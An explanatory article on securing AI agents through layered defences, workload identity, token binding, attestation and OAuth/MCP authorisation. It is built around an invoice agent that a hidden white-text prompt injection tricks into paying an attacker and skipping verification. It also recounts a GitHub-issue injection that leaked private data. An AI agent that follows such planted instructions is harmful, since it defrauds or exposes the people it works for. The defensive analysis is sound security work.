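# Defence in depth for AI agents: verifying identity and behaviour across connected systems

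## What defence in depth means for an AI agent connected to many systems

Defence in depth means protecting a system with several layers of control, so that the failure of one layer does not by itself cause a breach. The idea spread from the military to nuclear engineering and then to computer security, where organisations now apply it to AI agents. An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are functions or outside services the agent can call, such as a mailbox, a database or a payment interface. Many developers attach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data.

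When a program calls a tool, security engineers distinguish authentication, which establishes who or what is making the request, from authorisation, which decides whether that requester may do what it asks. Programs commonly present a token, a digital credential that states what its holder may do and is usually signed and time-limited. An agent may hold tokens for many services, run by different companies, and use all of them in one task.

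### From trenches to reactors to networks

In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Defense in Depth*, the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, traces defence in depth to the French and German armies of the First World War, which dug deep systems of connected trenches and strong points to stop an enemy from breaking through the front line. The people responsible for the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, borrowed the idea. Their "lines of defense" ran from trained operators and sealed fuel rods through shielding walls and backup cooling to a "last ditch" device that would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators' lives. By 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission had argued, in a report quoted in NRC (2016), that even the destruction of a reactor core would not endanger the public unless two further lines of defence also failed. Wellock dates the term "defense in depth"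 itself to 1958, again at Hanford. It became established after the Commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, applied it to civilian reactors in a 1965 letter to Congress.

The NRC's glossary entry *Defense-in-depth* describes the layers as independent and redundant, so that operators do not rely exclusively on any one layer, however robust. Independence is the harder of the two to achieve. If two cooling pumps share a power cable and the cable burns, both pumps stop. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one weakness or event defeats several layers at once. How much protection the layers give together depends heavily on how well their designers have avoided such failures. This is harder in computer security, because attackers deliberately look for weaknesses that the layers share.

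The US Department of Defense (2000) ordered a defence-in-depth strategy for its worldwide information network. The strategy covered the network itself, the perimeters of separate enclaves within it, the computers and applications inside those enclaves, and supporting services such as cryptographic key management. The policy also required officials to manage every connection so that weaknesses in one system would not undermine the protection of another. The department wrote the policy for military networks, but an agent connected to several systems raises the same concern.

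### Least privilege, complete mediation and the reference monitor

Extra layers help little if each one is flawed, and some of the best rules for building a sound layer date from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. A panel of experts reported in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) that the usual defence, a barrier around the machine and its users, would not be enough. The panel worried about a "malicious user" with legitimate access who writes a program to seize control from within.

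Anderson's report proposed a reference monitor, a single mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of authorised accesses. The list is like a table with a row for each requester, a column for each thing requested, and the permitted operations (read, write, execute) in the cells. Anderson required that nobody be able to tamper with the mechanism, that it run on every access, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise no one could know that it works. The commercial systems of the day fell well short. GCOS III, the operating system of one Honeywell machine, had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions including its supporting software, far too many to test completely.

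In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles drawn from experience. Least privilege means that every program and user works with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or error. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder told designers to be sceptical of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because somebody may have withdrawn the permission since then.

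Revocation, the withdrawal of a credential or permission before it expires, can be awkward when a user is in the middle of a task. Cutting the user off may cause severe disruption, but letting them finish may be unacceptable if the file's owner has just realised that it is sensitive.

Three more of their principles apply to layering. Fail-safe defaults mean that access is denied unless someone has explicitly granted it. Separation of privilege means that a lock needs two keys, which different people or programs can hold, as with a bank's safe-deposit box. Least common mechanism means sharing as little machinery as possible between users, which also guards against common-cause failure. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all eight principles as warnings rather than absolute rules because, they said, no one knew how to build a system without flaws.

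### Zero trust

Many organisations still concentrated their checks at the edge of the network. An employee who had logged in could reach many systems, and so could an intruder who had got past the firewall. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-207, sets out the alternative. The Jericho Forum, an industry group, had already publicised the case against trust based on network location in 2004, and John Kindervag later coined the term "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester.

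Under zero trust, systems do not trust a requester merely because of its network location or who owns the machine, and designers assume that an attacker is already inside. Rose and colleagues illustrate the weakness of the older approach with an airport, where passengers pass through one checkpoint and are all treated as screened once they reach the gates. The boarding area is an "implicit trust zone", and the checkpoint cannot apply any further rules to people who have passed it. Zero trust makes such zones as small as possible by moving the checks close to each resource.

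The architecture splits each check between a policy decision point, which determines whether to allow the request, and a policy enforcement point, which opens or closes the connection accordingly. For agents, an enforcement point is a component outside the model that a request must pass through and that can block it.

Under the seven tenets that Rose and colleagues list, an organisation:

- treats every data source and computing service as a resource to protect
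- secures all communication, wherever on the network it travels
- grants access to each resource per session, with the least privilege the task needs
- decides access by a policy that can take in the requester's identity, the state of its device and its recent behaviour
- monitors the security of every machine it owns or works with
- enforces authentication and authorisation before allowing access, and re-evaluates them as work goes on
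- collects information about all of this and uses it to improve its policies.

The definition of zero trust refers to "per-request" decisions, but the third tenet is looser. It grants access per session and allows trust to have been evaluated only "sometime recently". The difference hardly matters for a person who opens a file or two, but it matters more for an agent, which can do a lot of work in one session.

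### An invoice agent

A company might use an agent to handle its supplier invoices. The agent reads a mailbox, looks up the matching order in the company's database, asks an outside firm's agent to verify the supplier, and prepares a payment at the company's bank. It makes up to 7,200 calls an hour, too many for anyone to check each one beforehand.

The company gives some of its authority to the invoice agent, which gives a little of that to the outside firm's agent. Delegation means passing authority from a person to an agent, or from one agent to another. Attenuation is the rule that each delegation may narrow authority but never widen it. Here, the outside agent only needs to look up one supplier, so it doesn't need the authority to pay anyone.

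Suppose an invoice for 8,400 euros arrives in a supplier's name. Normally the order matches, the outside agent confirms that the supplier is genuine, and the invoice agent prepares a payment to the bank account on file. This time an attacker has sent the invoice and added a note, in white type on a white background, that the supplier has changed banks, that the money should go to a new account, and that the usual verification is unnecessary.

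### Why agents strain the older architecture

The hidden line is a prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads that makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. It is an indirect prompt injection because the attacker has no access to the AI system and plants the text where the system will later read it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains why this is so hard to stop. In SQL injection, a much older attack, somebody types database commands into a field on a web page. Programmers can fully prevent this because a database engine handles commands and data differently, and a well-built query keeps the two apart whatever the visitor types. A language model receives the developer's instructions and the invoice as one run of text, with no such division between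 them, and predicts what comes next.

Developers can train a model to favour their own instructions, or mark outside text as data. These measures can lower the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. David C is much more sceptical of filters that block known bad phrases, since an attacker can always reword, and thinks it very possible that no complete fix will ever exist. He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

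That expression comes from Hardy's short 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translated users' code for the machine, collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One of them named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the file, and the billing information was lost.

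A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone who lacks that authority tricks into using it for them. Hardy's compiler was misused in this way without anyone stealing a password. Hardy concluded that the compiler drew authority from two sources, its own licence and its user's, and couldn't keep them apart. It lacked provenance, the record of where a piece of data or a grant of authority came from. Hardy also found that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when somebody later gave the compiler a new permission. The owner of an agent runs the same risk with every tool they add.

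Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the debugging output and could not give it a ticket they did not have. This works because a programmer can write the compiler to use one ticket for statistics and another for the user's output. Tickets also help with an agent by limiting what it can reach. But when the agent legitimately holds both the invoice and the right to prepare payments, its model chooses how to combine them, and the attacker's text helps shape that choice.

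A language model cannot serve as its own reference monitor under Anderson's requirements, because attackers can influence it through the material it processes and nobody can test it completely. David C therefore emphasises deterministic safeguards, which are ordinary code outside the model that constrains what the system can do, and advises designers to consider the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to the model's tools. The article also repeats a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the invoice agent from preparing any payment while it was processing a stranger's invoice, so the company would have to give that step to a separate component working from checked data.

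Microsoft takes a similar approach in *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth*, which divides an agent's protection into the model, a safety system of filters and logs, the application built around them, and "positioning", meaning what users are told about the product. It treats the application as decisive because that is the only part a company building on somebody else's model fully controls. On this view, code must determine when a person reviews an action, because the review isn't a reliable safeguard if the model can reason its way out of requesting it.

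The other strain arises because the invoice agent connects systems that different people secured separately. The mail provider built its checks for people reading mail, and the bank built its own for an accounts department. Through the agent, a sentence in a stranger's email can become a payment instruction within seconds, and neither organisation sees the whole path. Zero trust does not entirely cover this. Rose and colleagues limit their tenets to work within an organisation or with its partners, because an organisation cannot impose internal policies on the general public. But the public can send email to the agent's mailbox, and one email may be enough to give an attacker partial control of the agent. Anderson had already warned that computers in a network accept one another's messages on questionable grounds, so a malicious user who controls one node may compromise the whole network.

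### One invoice, six layers

Six layers can stand between the altered invoice and the company's money.

1. **Identity:** the invoice agent shows the database, the outside firm and the bank which program is calling by means of a workload identity, an identity issued to a running program and proved with cryptographic keys instead of a password.
2. **Limited authority:** its token for the bank allows it to prepare supplier payments up to 10,000 euros and nothing else, and whatever it delegates to the outside agent covers the verification of this one supplier.
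3. **A check on each action:** an enforcement point in front of the bank compares the payment with the order and with the account on file, finds a different account number and refuses.
4. **Monitoring:** software that watches the agent's behaviour notices that it has skipped the verification it normally requests, and pauses it.
5. **Agreement between systems:** when staff revoke the agent's access, every system has to stop accepting its tokens promptly, because a delay of five minutes at one of them leaves room for up to 600 more calls.
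6. **Containment:** if a fraudulent payment does get through, a daily limit at the bank caps the loss, and network restrictions keep the agent from reaching anything beyond the four systems it needs.

The layers are not equally useful against this attack. Identity checks alone would let the fraudulent payment pass, because the real agent is requesting it with its real key. The amount is also within the token's limit. Comparing the account number with the one on file catches the fraud, but only if the agent cannot edit that file. If it can, the same hidden line could make it change the stored account number before preparing the payment, and the check would find a match.

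### What five governments' agencies advise

On 1 May 2026, six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance called *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* (US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency [CISA], 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to handle agents within their existing security practice, including defence in depth and zero trust, rather than as a separate discipline. They recommend overlapping controls at every point where information enters or leaves the system, from user inputs to tool calls. They also recommend separate agents for separate functions, with strict controls on what one agent passes to another.

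The agencies say developers should build each agent as a distinct "principal", Saltzer and Schroeder's term for the entity that receives authorisations and answers for their use. Each agent gets its own keys or certificates, and agents and services prove their identities to each other on every call. A registry lists all existing agents, so that systems can refuse any agent or key missing from it. To illustrate the risk without such controls, the agencies describe an organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every recorded action.

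For actions, the agencies recommend verifying identity and authorisation at a central policy decision point for each request, which is stricter than the per-session tenet in the NIST publication. They also recommend fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call. In their scenario, a customer-support agent relies on remembered authorisation decisions, so an attacker who takes over one component can call account functions that needed a new check each time. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted this shortcut in 1975. However, every agent depends on the central decision point, so an error in its policy affects all of them at once.

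The agencies give no measurements of how much any of these controls helps. They describe current methods for evaluating agent security as immature, with gaps that make reliable validation "nearly impossible". Their recommendations rest on older security practice and plausible scenarios. This is a reasonable basis for advice, but it doesn't show how well the layers protect against a determined attacker.

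That uncertainty helps explain the agencies' most restrictive advice, which is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This is slightly inconsistent with other parts of the same document, where they recommend agreement among several agents plus human approval for high-stakes actions. Perhaps they expect many organisations to go further than advised. They do suggest starting with low-risk tasks and widening an agent's access in phases, and they want system designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when a person must approve an action. A company that took the low-risk limit literally would let the invoice agent read the mailbox and match invoices to orders, but would have its accounts staff prepare payments.

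## Proving which agent is making a request

When the invoice agent calls the company's database, it can be identified in several ways. Its operator is the company. Its application is the software the company built around one version of a model, with prompts and tools that staff can edit. Several copies of the application may run at once, each serving a different member of the accounts department. If the model's provider replaces the model overnight, the operator and application stay the same, but the agent may behave differently.

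Standards writers are still working out which of these an identifier should refer to. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a November 2026 discussion between the OAuth and WIMSE working groups at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. OAuth is the usual standard for issuing tokens, and WIMSE is a newer effort to identify programs that call one another across systems. OAuth gives every client application an identifier, but people who use OAuth have often been vague about whether the identifier refers to the software or to one running copy of it. This vagueness causes more trouble when agents create subagents, because the service receiving a request may need to know about the parent, the subagent or neither.

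*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends a persistent identity for the agent's whole life and a separate identity for each running instance. The guidance does not fully explain how the two fit together, but they are compatible if a register links each short-lived instance to the agent's long-lived entry.

The credentials in common use establish different things:

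| Credential | What the receiving system can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| API key (a fixed secret string) | The caller has a copy of the key | Which program, machine or person is using it |
| A user's own login | The request comes through that user's account | Whether the user or an agent is acting |
| Service account or OAuth client secret | The caller has the secret of one registered application | Which copy is running, with which model and prompts, and for whom |
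| Workload certificate | The caller is a process that met set conditions on an approved machine | Model version, prompts and user, unless the conditions cover them |
| Attestation evidence | Which software and settings the machine loaded | Anything outside the measurement, including text the agent has read since |
| Token naming agent and user | Which agent is acting, and for whom | Whether the user wanted this particular action |

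### Workload identity with SPIFFE and SPIRE

A program that proves its identity with a password has to store that password, and anyone who can read the stored copy can impersonate the program. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard that avoids this problem. SPIRE, the software most organisations use to run it, inspects the program and its machine from outside instead of asking the program for a secret.

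1. **Registering the agent.** An administrator adds an entry to the SPIRE server, which signs all identities. As SecureW2's *Workload Identity* explains, the entry contains the agent's name, a set of "selectors" (conditions that the process must meet) and a parent ID, which determines the machines that may obtain this identity.
2. **Checking the machine.** Each machine runs a SPIRE helper program. (SPIRE's developers call the helper an "agent", though it involves no AI.) The helper has to show the server that its machine is legitimate, for instance with records from the cloud provider or readings from a security chip. The server then issues the helper an identity of its own.
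3. **Checking the process.** The invoice agent contacts the helper through a channel that exists only inside the machine, and presents no password. The helper finds out from the operating system or the container platform what kind of process is at the other end. Evertrust, a certificate-management company, lists the user account, the container and the system service among the things it can check. The helper compares the answers with the selectors.
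4. **Issuing the certificate.** If they match, the invoice agent receives a short-lived certificate with a private key, plus a "trust bundle" of public keys for verifying other programs' certificates. The helper supplies a fresh certificate before the old one expires.
5. **Authenticating both ends.** The agent and the database connect through mutual TLS. On an ordinary secure website only the site proves its identity, but here both sides present certificates. Each also signs part of the opening exchange with its private key, which somebody who had merely copied the certificate could not do. In an example from JumpCloud's *What is SPIFFE/SPIRE SVIDs for Agents?*, the database verifies the certificate's signature and expiry date before it allows the connection.

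The database also has to check that the name in the certificate is on its list of accepted names. Otherwise any program with a valid certificate from the same company could connect, even one that has no need for the database.

CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* describes the two checks as covering the infrastructure a program runs on and how the program was installed there. Neither check looks at what the program does. The choice of selectors also matters, because if the only selector is a user account, every program running under that account can collect the invoice agent's certificate. If three copies of the agent match the same entry, all three receive the same name, so a log that records only the name cannot show which copy made a payment.

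SPIFFE and SPIRE are mature by the standards of this field. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts both projects, moved SPIRE to its highest maturity level in August 2022, according to KubeDojo's *Workload Identity with SPIFFE/SPIRE*. SPIFFE and SPIRE work best within one organisation. To accept the invoice agent's certificate, the bank would have to obtain the company's trust bundle, keep it up to date, and decide which of the company's programs may access the account. Many outside services accept OAuth tokens instead.

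### Tokens that only their holder can use

Most agent credentials are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post that draws on public comments, describes how tokens and API keys end up unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. An agent makes leaks more likely because it carries its tokens through many tools and networks.

One remedy is to bind the token to a private key that the agent never sends. With mutual TLS binding, which the IETF standardised in 2020, the server that issues the token puts in it a fingerprint of the agent's certificate, a short value computed from the certificate and in practice unique to it. When the agent calls the bank, the bank computes the fingerprint of the certificate used for the connection and compares it with the one in the token. A thief who copied the token from a log can present it, but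 cannot open a connection with the agent's certificate without the private key, so the bank refuses the request.

This method is less practical when certificates are short-lived. Each new certificate has a new fingerprint, so an agent that changes its certificate every hour also needs a new token every hour. The method also requires the bank to see the agent's certificate, which is awkward if a proxy between them ends the secure connection and starts another.

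Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an IETF standard from 2023, does the same job without client certificates:

1. The agent generates a pair of keys and shows the token server that it holds the private one.
2. The server issues a token containing a fingerprint of the public key.
3. For every call, the agent signs a small new statement, the proof, containing the type of request, the address it is going to, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token.
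4. The bank verifies the signature and confirms that the key matches the fingerprint in the token and that the proof matches the request.

A thief cannot use a stolen token alone, because the last step requires a signed proof that the thief cannot produce. Stealing a proof as well helps only a little, because each proof works for one type of request to one address, expires quickly, and carries a number that lets the bank reject it if it has been used before. However, the proof does not normally cover the body of the request, so a thief who intercepts a token and an unused proof might still change the amount of a payment.

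NIST expects DPoP to mitigate "many token theft scenarios", and it is right to say "many" rather than "all". DPoP binds a token to the agent's key, so a thief who copies the token can't use it without that key. But an intruder who controls the agent's process can have it sign whatever they like, even if a security chip prevents the key from leaving the machine.

On 15 September 2026, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines advise federal agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens.

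### Registries of approved agents

A certificate or bound token identifies a caller by name, but someone still has to record what that name refers to. The Coalition for Secure AI wants an agent registry to hold each agent's identifier and version, the certificates or keys it may use, its status (active, revoked or deprecated), its owner's contact details and its risk level. A database can then refuse requests from retired agents as well as unknown ones.

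In *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, a 2026 position paper from the identity-software company WSO2, Kalyanasundaram insists that every agent must have a unique identity and an owner who is liable for it. Ownership matters because organisations lose track of their programs' accounts. The paper cites an industry report that counted about 144 non-human identities for every human one in enterprises. That figure includes service accounts and API keys as well as agents, and companies that sell identity software have an interest in large numbers. Still, even a tenth as many would be more than most administrators could review by hand.

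A registry covers only the organisation that keeps it. In PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the US intelligence official Doug Cossa acknowledged that the government had no unified system for establishing agents' identities across its agencies.

### Remote attestation

A registry may list version 4.2 of an invoice agent while the machine runs something else. The Coalition for Secure AI warns of an attacker who swaps the approved model for another while the agent keeps its credentials. Remote attestation lets a machine give a distant system evidence of what it has loaded.

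The coalition's version uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area of a processor that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. Intel, AMD and Arm all offer one. The agent's code runs inside this area, which also generates a key pair. The processor computes a fingerprint of the code, called a measurement, and signs a "quote" that ties the measurement to the new key. An attestation service checks the quote and issues a short-lived certificate or token. If somebody changes the code, the measurement changes too, and the service does not issue one.

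The coalition also recommends a signed manifest for agents that do riskier work. This file lists the approved code and model, their versions, and who signed it. If the manifest is missing or doesn't match what the machine has loaded, the agent loses access to high-impact actions.

Attestation covers only what the designers chose to measure. Many companies call a provider's model over the internet, so measuring their own machines covers the program that calls the model but not the model itself. Prompts that the agent fetches from a database after starting are also not measured unless the designers add them. Software with a security hole can still pass attestation.

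### Agents that meet on the open web

The outside firm that verifies suppliers may receive calls from thousands of companies' agents, and it cannot register them all beforehand. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that such a service verify a signed, time-limited credential on each request and give unknown agents little access at first, such as read-only access.

An agent can sign selected parts of its web request, typically including the destination and the time, and attach the signature with a reference to its key. The receiving service fetches the matching public key from a page that the agent's operator publishes, and uses it to verify the signature. A valid signature means that somebody with the operator's key sent the request and that nobody has altered the signed parts. The IETF standardised the general method, HTTP Message Signatures, in 2024, and in 2025 it formed a working group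 called Web Bot Auth to adapt the method to bots and agents. In October 2025, Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol, which Forkast describes as a cryptographic framework for verifying agents that make payments.

Agents also need to learn what other agents can do. In the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), created in 2025 and now governed by the Linux Foundation, each agent publishes an "Agent Card" at a standard address. The card lists the agent's identity, its capabilities and how callers must authenticate. A more recent revision of the protocol added signatures to the cards. A signature shows who published the card and that nobody has changed it since, but a dishonest publisher can still sign a false list of skills. Kalyanasundaram therefore seems to claim too much in arguing that signatures deal with "capability spoofing", in which a malicious agent advertises skills it doesn't have. The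 invoice agent still needs some other reason to trust the publisher.

### Its own identity or its user's

Many agents have no identity of their own. Someone gives the agent their password, or starts it from their own account, and it acts as them. This takes no setup and works with every service the person already uses. NIST observes that many developers like to run agents on their own computers this way.

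Kalyanasundaram objects that when an agent uses a person's credentials, the logs cannot distinguish the agent's actions from the person's. The agent also receives all of the person's permissions, which cannot be narrowed to fit its task. A service account separates the agent from the person, but typically has no owner or expiry date. Workload identity is better on both counts but doesn't show who the agent is acting for, so Kalyanasundaram combines it with a token that names both the agent and the user.

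Flanagan is concerned that identifying agents could compromise their users' privacy. An agent might search for affordable housing, manage a medical condition, or book a flight to a job interview that its user's employer doesn't know about. If it carries the same identifier everywhere, different services could link these activities and work out a good deal about the person. Flanagan doesn't want agents to pose as their users, but points out that a service can often verify that an agent is authorised to take an action without learning who authorised it. Some companies could also use identification to turn away agents that threaten their business, such as those that compare prices without ever seeing an advertisement.

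There is a strong case for giving the invoice agent its own identity. The company needs to be able to shut the agent off without locking an accounts clerk out of the bank, and an auditor needs to know whether the agent or the clerk prepared a payment. But for a person's shopping agent, a permanent identifier that every shop can read has real drawbacks, and a separate credential for each shop might work just as well.

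In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) requested public comment on how to identify AI agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked what information an agent's identity needs to include, whether it should be fixed or change with the task, and whether it should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisations. They also asked what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. The standards under consideration include SPIFFE and OAuth. The proposed project covers agents inside enterprises, where the owner has more control, and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later.

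The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, some of which disputed that scope. In a response from the Digital Chamber, a blockchain trade association, Beaudet and Rufrano warned that standards which ignore consumer and government agents would have gaps "from day one". They wanted NIST to extend established protocols rather than replace them, and to keep identity separate from authorisation. By contrast, The Box Commons, a trade association still in formation, argued in its *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* that an agent's identity is incomplete without verified evidence that it behaves safely. It proposed requiring certification for sensitive work and wanted to link certification to insurance.

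By August, NIST had published a post calling for agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system operating them. NIST accepts that this is much harder for consumer services, which have little control over the agents that visit them and may be unable to tell an agent from a person. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for passkeys, is working on credentials for agents that are tied to their users, but NIST says the work is in its early phases.

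A conference session on 10 November 2026 was about the next steps. According to its programme entry, Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the session would cover the feedback and a planned project to demonstrate identification, authentication and authorisation for agents. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI" for "Super Intelligence", the US administration's term for AI. In November, the page had a summary of the comments and a rolling invitation for feedback, but the draft project description had not yet been published. Nine months after the concept paper, NIST had a clear preference but no tested design.

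### Where identity breaks

If the company gives the invoice agent an API key that an old reporting script already uses, the bank cannot tell the two apart, and if staff cancel the key after an incident, the reports stop as well. Agents can also pick up passwords partway through a task. MCP's elicitation feature requests further input from the user, and NIST warns that someone could use it to collect login details, although the protocol's documentation advises against requesting sensitive information this way. The Coalition for Secure AI's advice on shared accounts is not entirely consistent. It tells organisations to eliminate them as a first step, but one of its patterns lets a "crew" of cooperating agents share a service account, with keys in protected hardware. The hardware protects the keys from theft, but an investigator would still have to work out which agent did what.

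An attacker can register a lookalike domain, one letter different from the outside firm's, publish genuine keys there, and sign a convincing Agent Card. Every signature will verify because the attacker owns that domain. The invoice agent is safe only if its connection settings contain the exact domain from the company's contract with the firm, rather than a plausible name the model picked from a search. Loose SPIRE selectors create the same problem inside the company.

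If staff retire an agent but nobody updates its registry entry, its keys may keep working with no one watching them. Kalyanasundaram wants retirement to remove the identities of any subagents too, since these can otherwise remain after the agent is gone. If registering a new agent takes a week and a team needs it today, somebody will probably lend it a password. Making every connected system reflect a change to the registry is a separate problem.

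An agent's certificate can remain valid after its prompt changes. The invoice agent's instructions might be in a text file that a dozen employees can edit. One of them adds a line telling the agent to skip supplier verification for invoices under 5,000 euros. The program, user account and machine stay the same, so the selectors still match and SPIRE renews the certificate as usual. The bank has no sign that anything has changed. The company could add a fingerprint of the prompt file and the list of tools to the signed manifest, so that an unapproved edit would fail attestation. Someone would then have to approve and sign every legitimate edit, which is reasonable for an agent that handles payments but tedious for one that summarises meetings. This check would still not detect an operator changing what a tool does while keeping its name.

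### Why a hijacked agent still passes

The altered invoice can work without any of these failures. The hidden line changes what the model does, but the agent's program is unchanged and still runs on the same machine with the same private key. Mutual TLS therefore succeeds, and the DPoP proof is valid because the real agent signed it. Attestation also succeeds, because it measures the software the machine loaded, not the emails the software has read since. The bank correctly verifies that the request to pay the attacker came from the company's invoice agent.

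In its comments to NIST, SpruceID, a company that builds digital identity software, compared prompt injection to a "presentation attack" on a biometric system, such as holding a photograph up to a face scanner. In both cases, the equipment is genuine but the input is deceptive. However, a scanner can look for signs of a live face, such as depth or movement, while an agent has no equally dependable way to tell that a sentence in an invoice is an instruction from a stranger.

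Kalyanasundaram discusses a May 2025 demonstration in which researchers planted instructions in a public issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An AI assistant connected through MCP read the issue and leaked data from its user's private projects. Kalyanasundaram attributes the leak to the lack of an "identity and permission boundary" around the assistant. The argument for a permission boundary is convincing, because a token limited to the public project would have kept the private ones out of reach. Identity is a less plausible remedy, since an assistant with its own certificate would have read the same issue and followed the same instructions. The certification that the Box Commons proposes has a similar limit, because it would be based on an agent's behaviour in tests done before the malicious text arrives.

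Identity is more useful once somebody has noticed the fraud. If every running copy of the agent has its own name, staff can trace the payment to one copy and stop that copy while the others keep paying suppliers. Refusing to renew its certificate may not be quick enough, because the hijacked copy can keep opening new connections until the current certificate expires.

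## Passing a person's authority to an agent and on to other agents

A hijacked invoice agent still has valid credentials, so the harm it can do depends on how much authority they carry. That authority comes from a person, such as an accounts clerk who can read the department's mailbox, look up orders and prepare payments, and who wants the agent to do part of this work. OAuth lets the clerk give the agent only the access it needs for that part, whereas sharing a password would give it all of the clerk's access.

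### From the user's consent to the tool's check

OAuth defines four roles. The clerk, on whose behalf the agent acts, is the resource owner. The agent is the client. The resource server is the MCP server, a program that offers tools over MCP and here provides access to the mailbox. The authorisation server, often part of the company's login system, obtains the clerk's consent and issues tokens.

Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, follows a desktop assistant as it fetches a document from a file store it has never used before. The invoice agent would reach the mailbox in much the same way:

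1. The agent calls the mailbox server without a token. The server refuses, and its reply includes the address of a file listing the authorisation servers it trusts.
2. The agent identifies itself to one of these authorisation servers. The two may have no earlier relationship, so the agent's identifier can be a web address where its developer publishes a description of it.
3. The agent opens the authorisation server's page in the clerk's browser and requests particular scopes, which are named permissions such as reading the invoices folder. The clerk signs in on that page and approves. The agent never sees the password.
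4. The browser returns a one-time code, which the agent exchanges for a token. A thief who intercepts the code can't use it, because the agent must also reveal a random secret. It sent only a fingerprint of that secret with its first request.
5. The agent attaches the token to every call. Each time, the mailbox server checks that the token is valid, that the authorisation server issued it for this mailbox server, and that its scopes cover the request.

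If the agent later tries to delete an email, the server rejects the request and identifies the missing scope. The agent can then send a new authorisation request for that scope, which is called step-up authorisation.

Dissanayaka points out that OAuth captures consent only once, while the agent may act on it hundreds of calls later in ways the person never pictured. A valid token shows that the clerk granted a permission, but not that the clerk would want it used this way.

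### The MCP rules of July 2026

By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month (Anthropic, *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, 2026), so its authorisation rules affect many agents. The current rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, date from 28 July 2026. They require a client to name the server it wants a token for, and a server to reject any token that the authorisation server did not issue for it.

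Suppose the invoice agent also uses a currency converter, and both the converter and the mailbox server trust the company's login system. If tokens did not name the server they were meant for, a malicious converter could take the token it received from the agent and read the clerk's mail with it. Under the rules, the mailbox server finds the converter's name in the token and refuses access.

Servers also must not forward the tokens they receive. If the mailbox server needs a file from a storage service behind it, it must get a separate token for that service. Dissanayaka explains that if servers forwarded tokens, someone could steal and reuse a token at any server in the chain.

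Model Context Protocol (2025) already required naming the server in June 2025. Model Context Protocol (2026), which announced the release candidate for the July revision, listed six changes to authorisation, one of which addresses the "mix-up attack". An agent with many tools deals with many authorisation servers, and an attacker who controls one of them may try to get the agent to send it a code issued by an honest one. The agent must now record which authorisation server should answer and compare that with the name in the reply. If the reply contains no name, and the authorisation server has never advertised that it includes one, the agent may still proceed. The project expects to tighten this in a later revision.

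A much larger gap is that authorisation as a whole is optional, as it was in the Model Context Protocol (2025) revision of November 2025, so a developer can publish a server that accepts calls from anyone and still comply with the protocol. Servers that run on the user's own machine and communicate through standard input and output take their credentials from the machine's settings instead. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also states that binding a token to one server works only "when the Authorization Server supports the capability". Without that support, the MCP server must verify in some other way that the token is meant for it, and a careless developer may skip the check.

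Such carelessness seems to be common. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) cites a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live remote MCP servers. More than 40% offered tools with no authentication, and all 119 of the OAuth servers tested had at least one authentication flaw.

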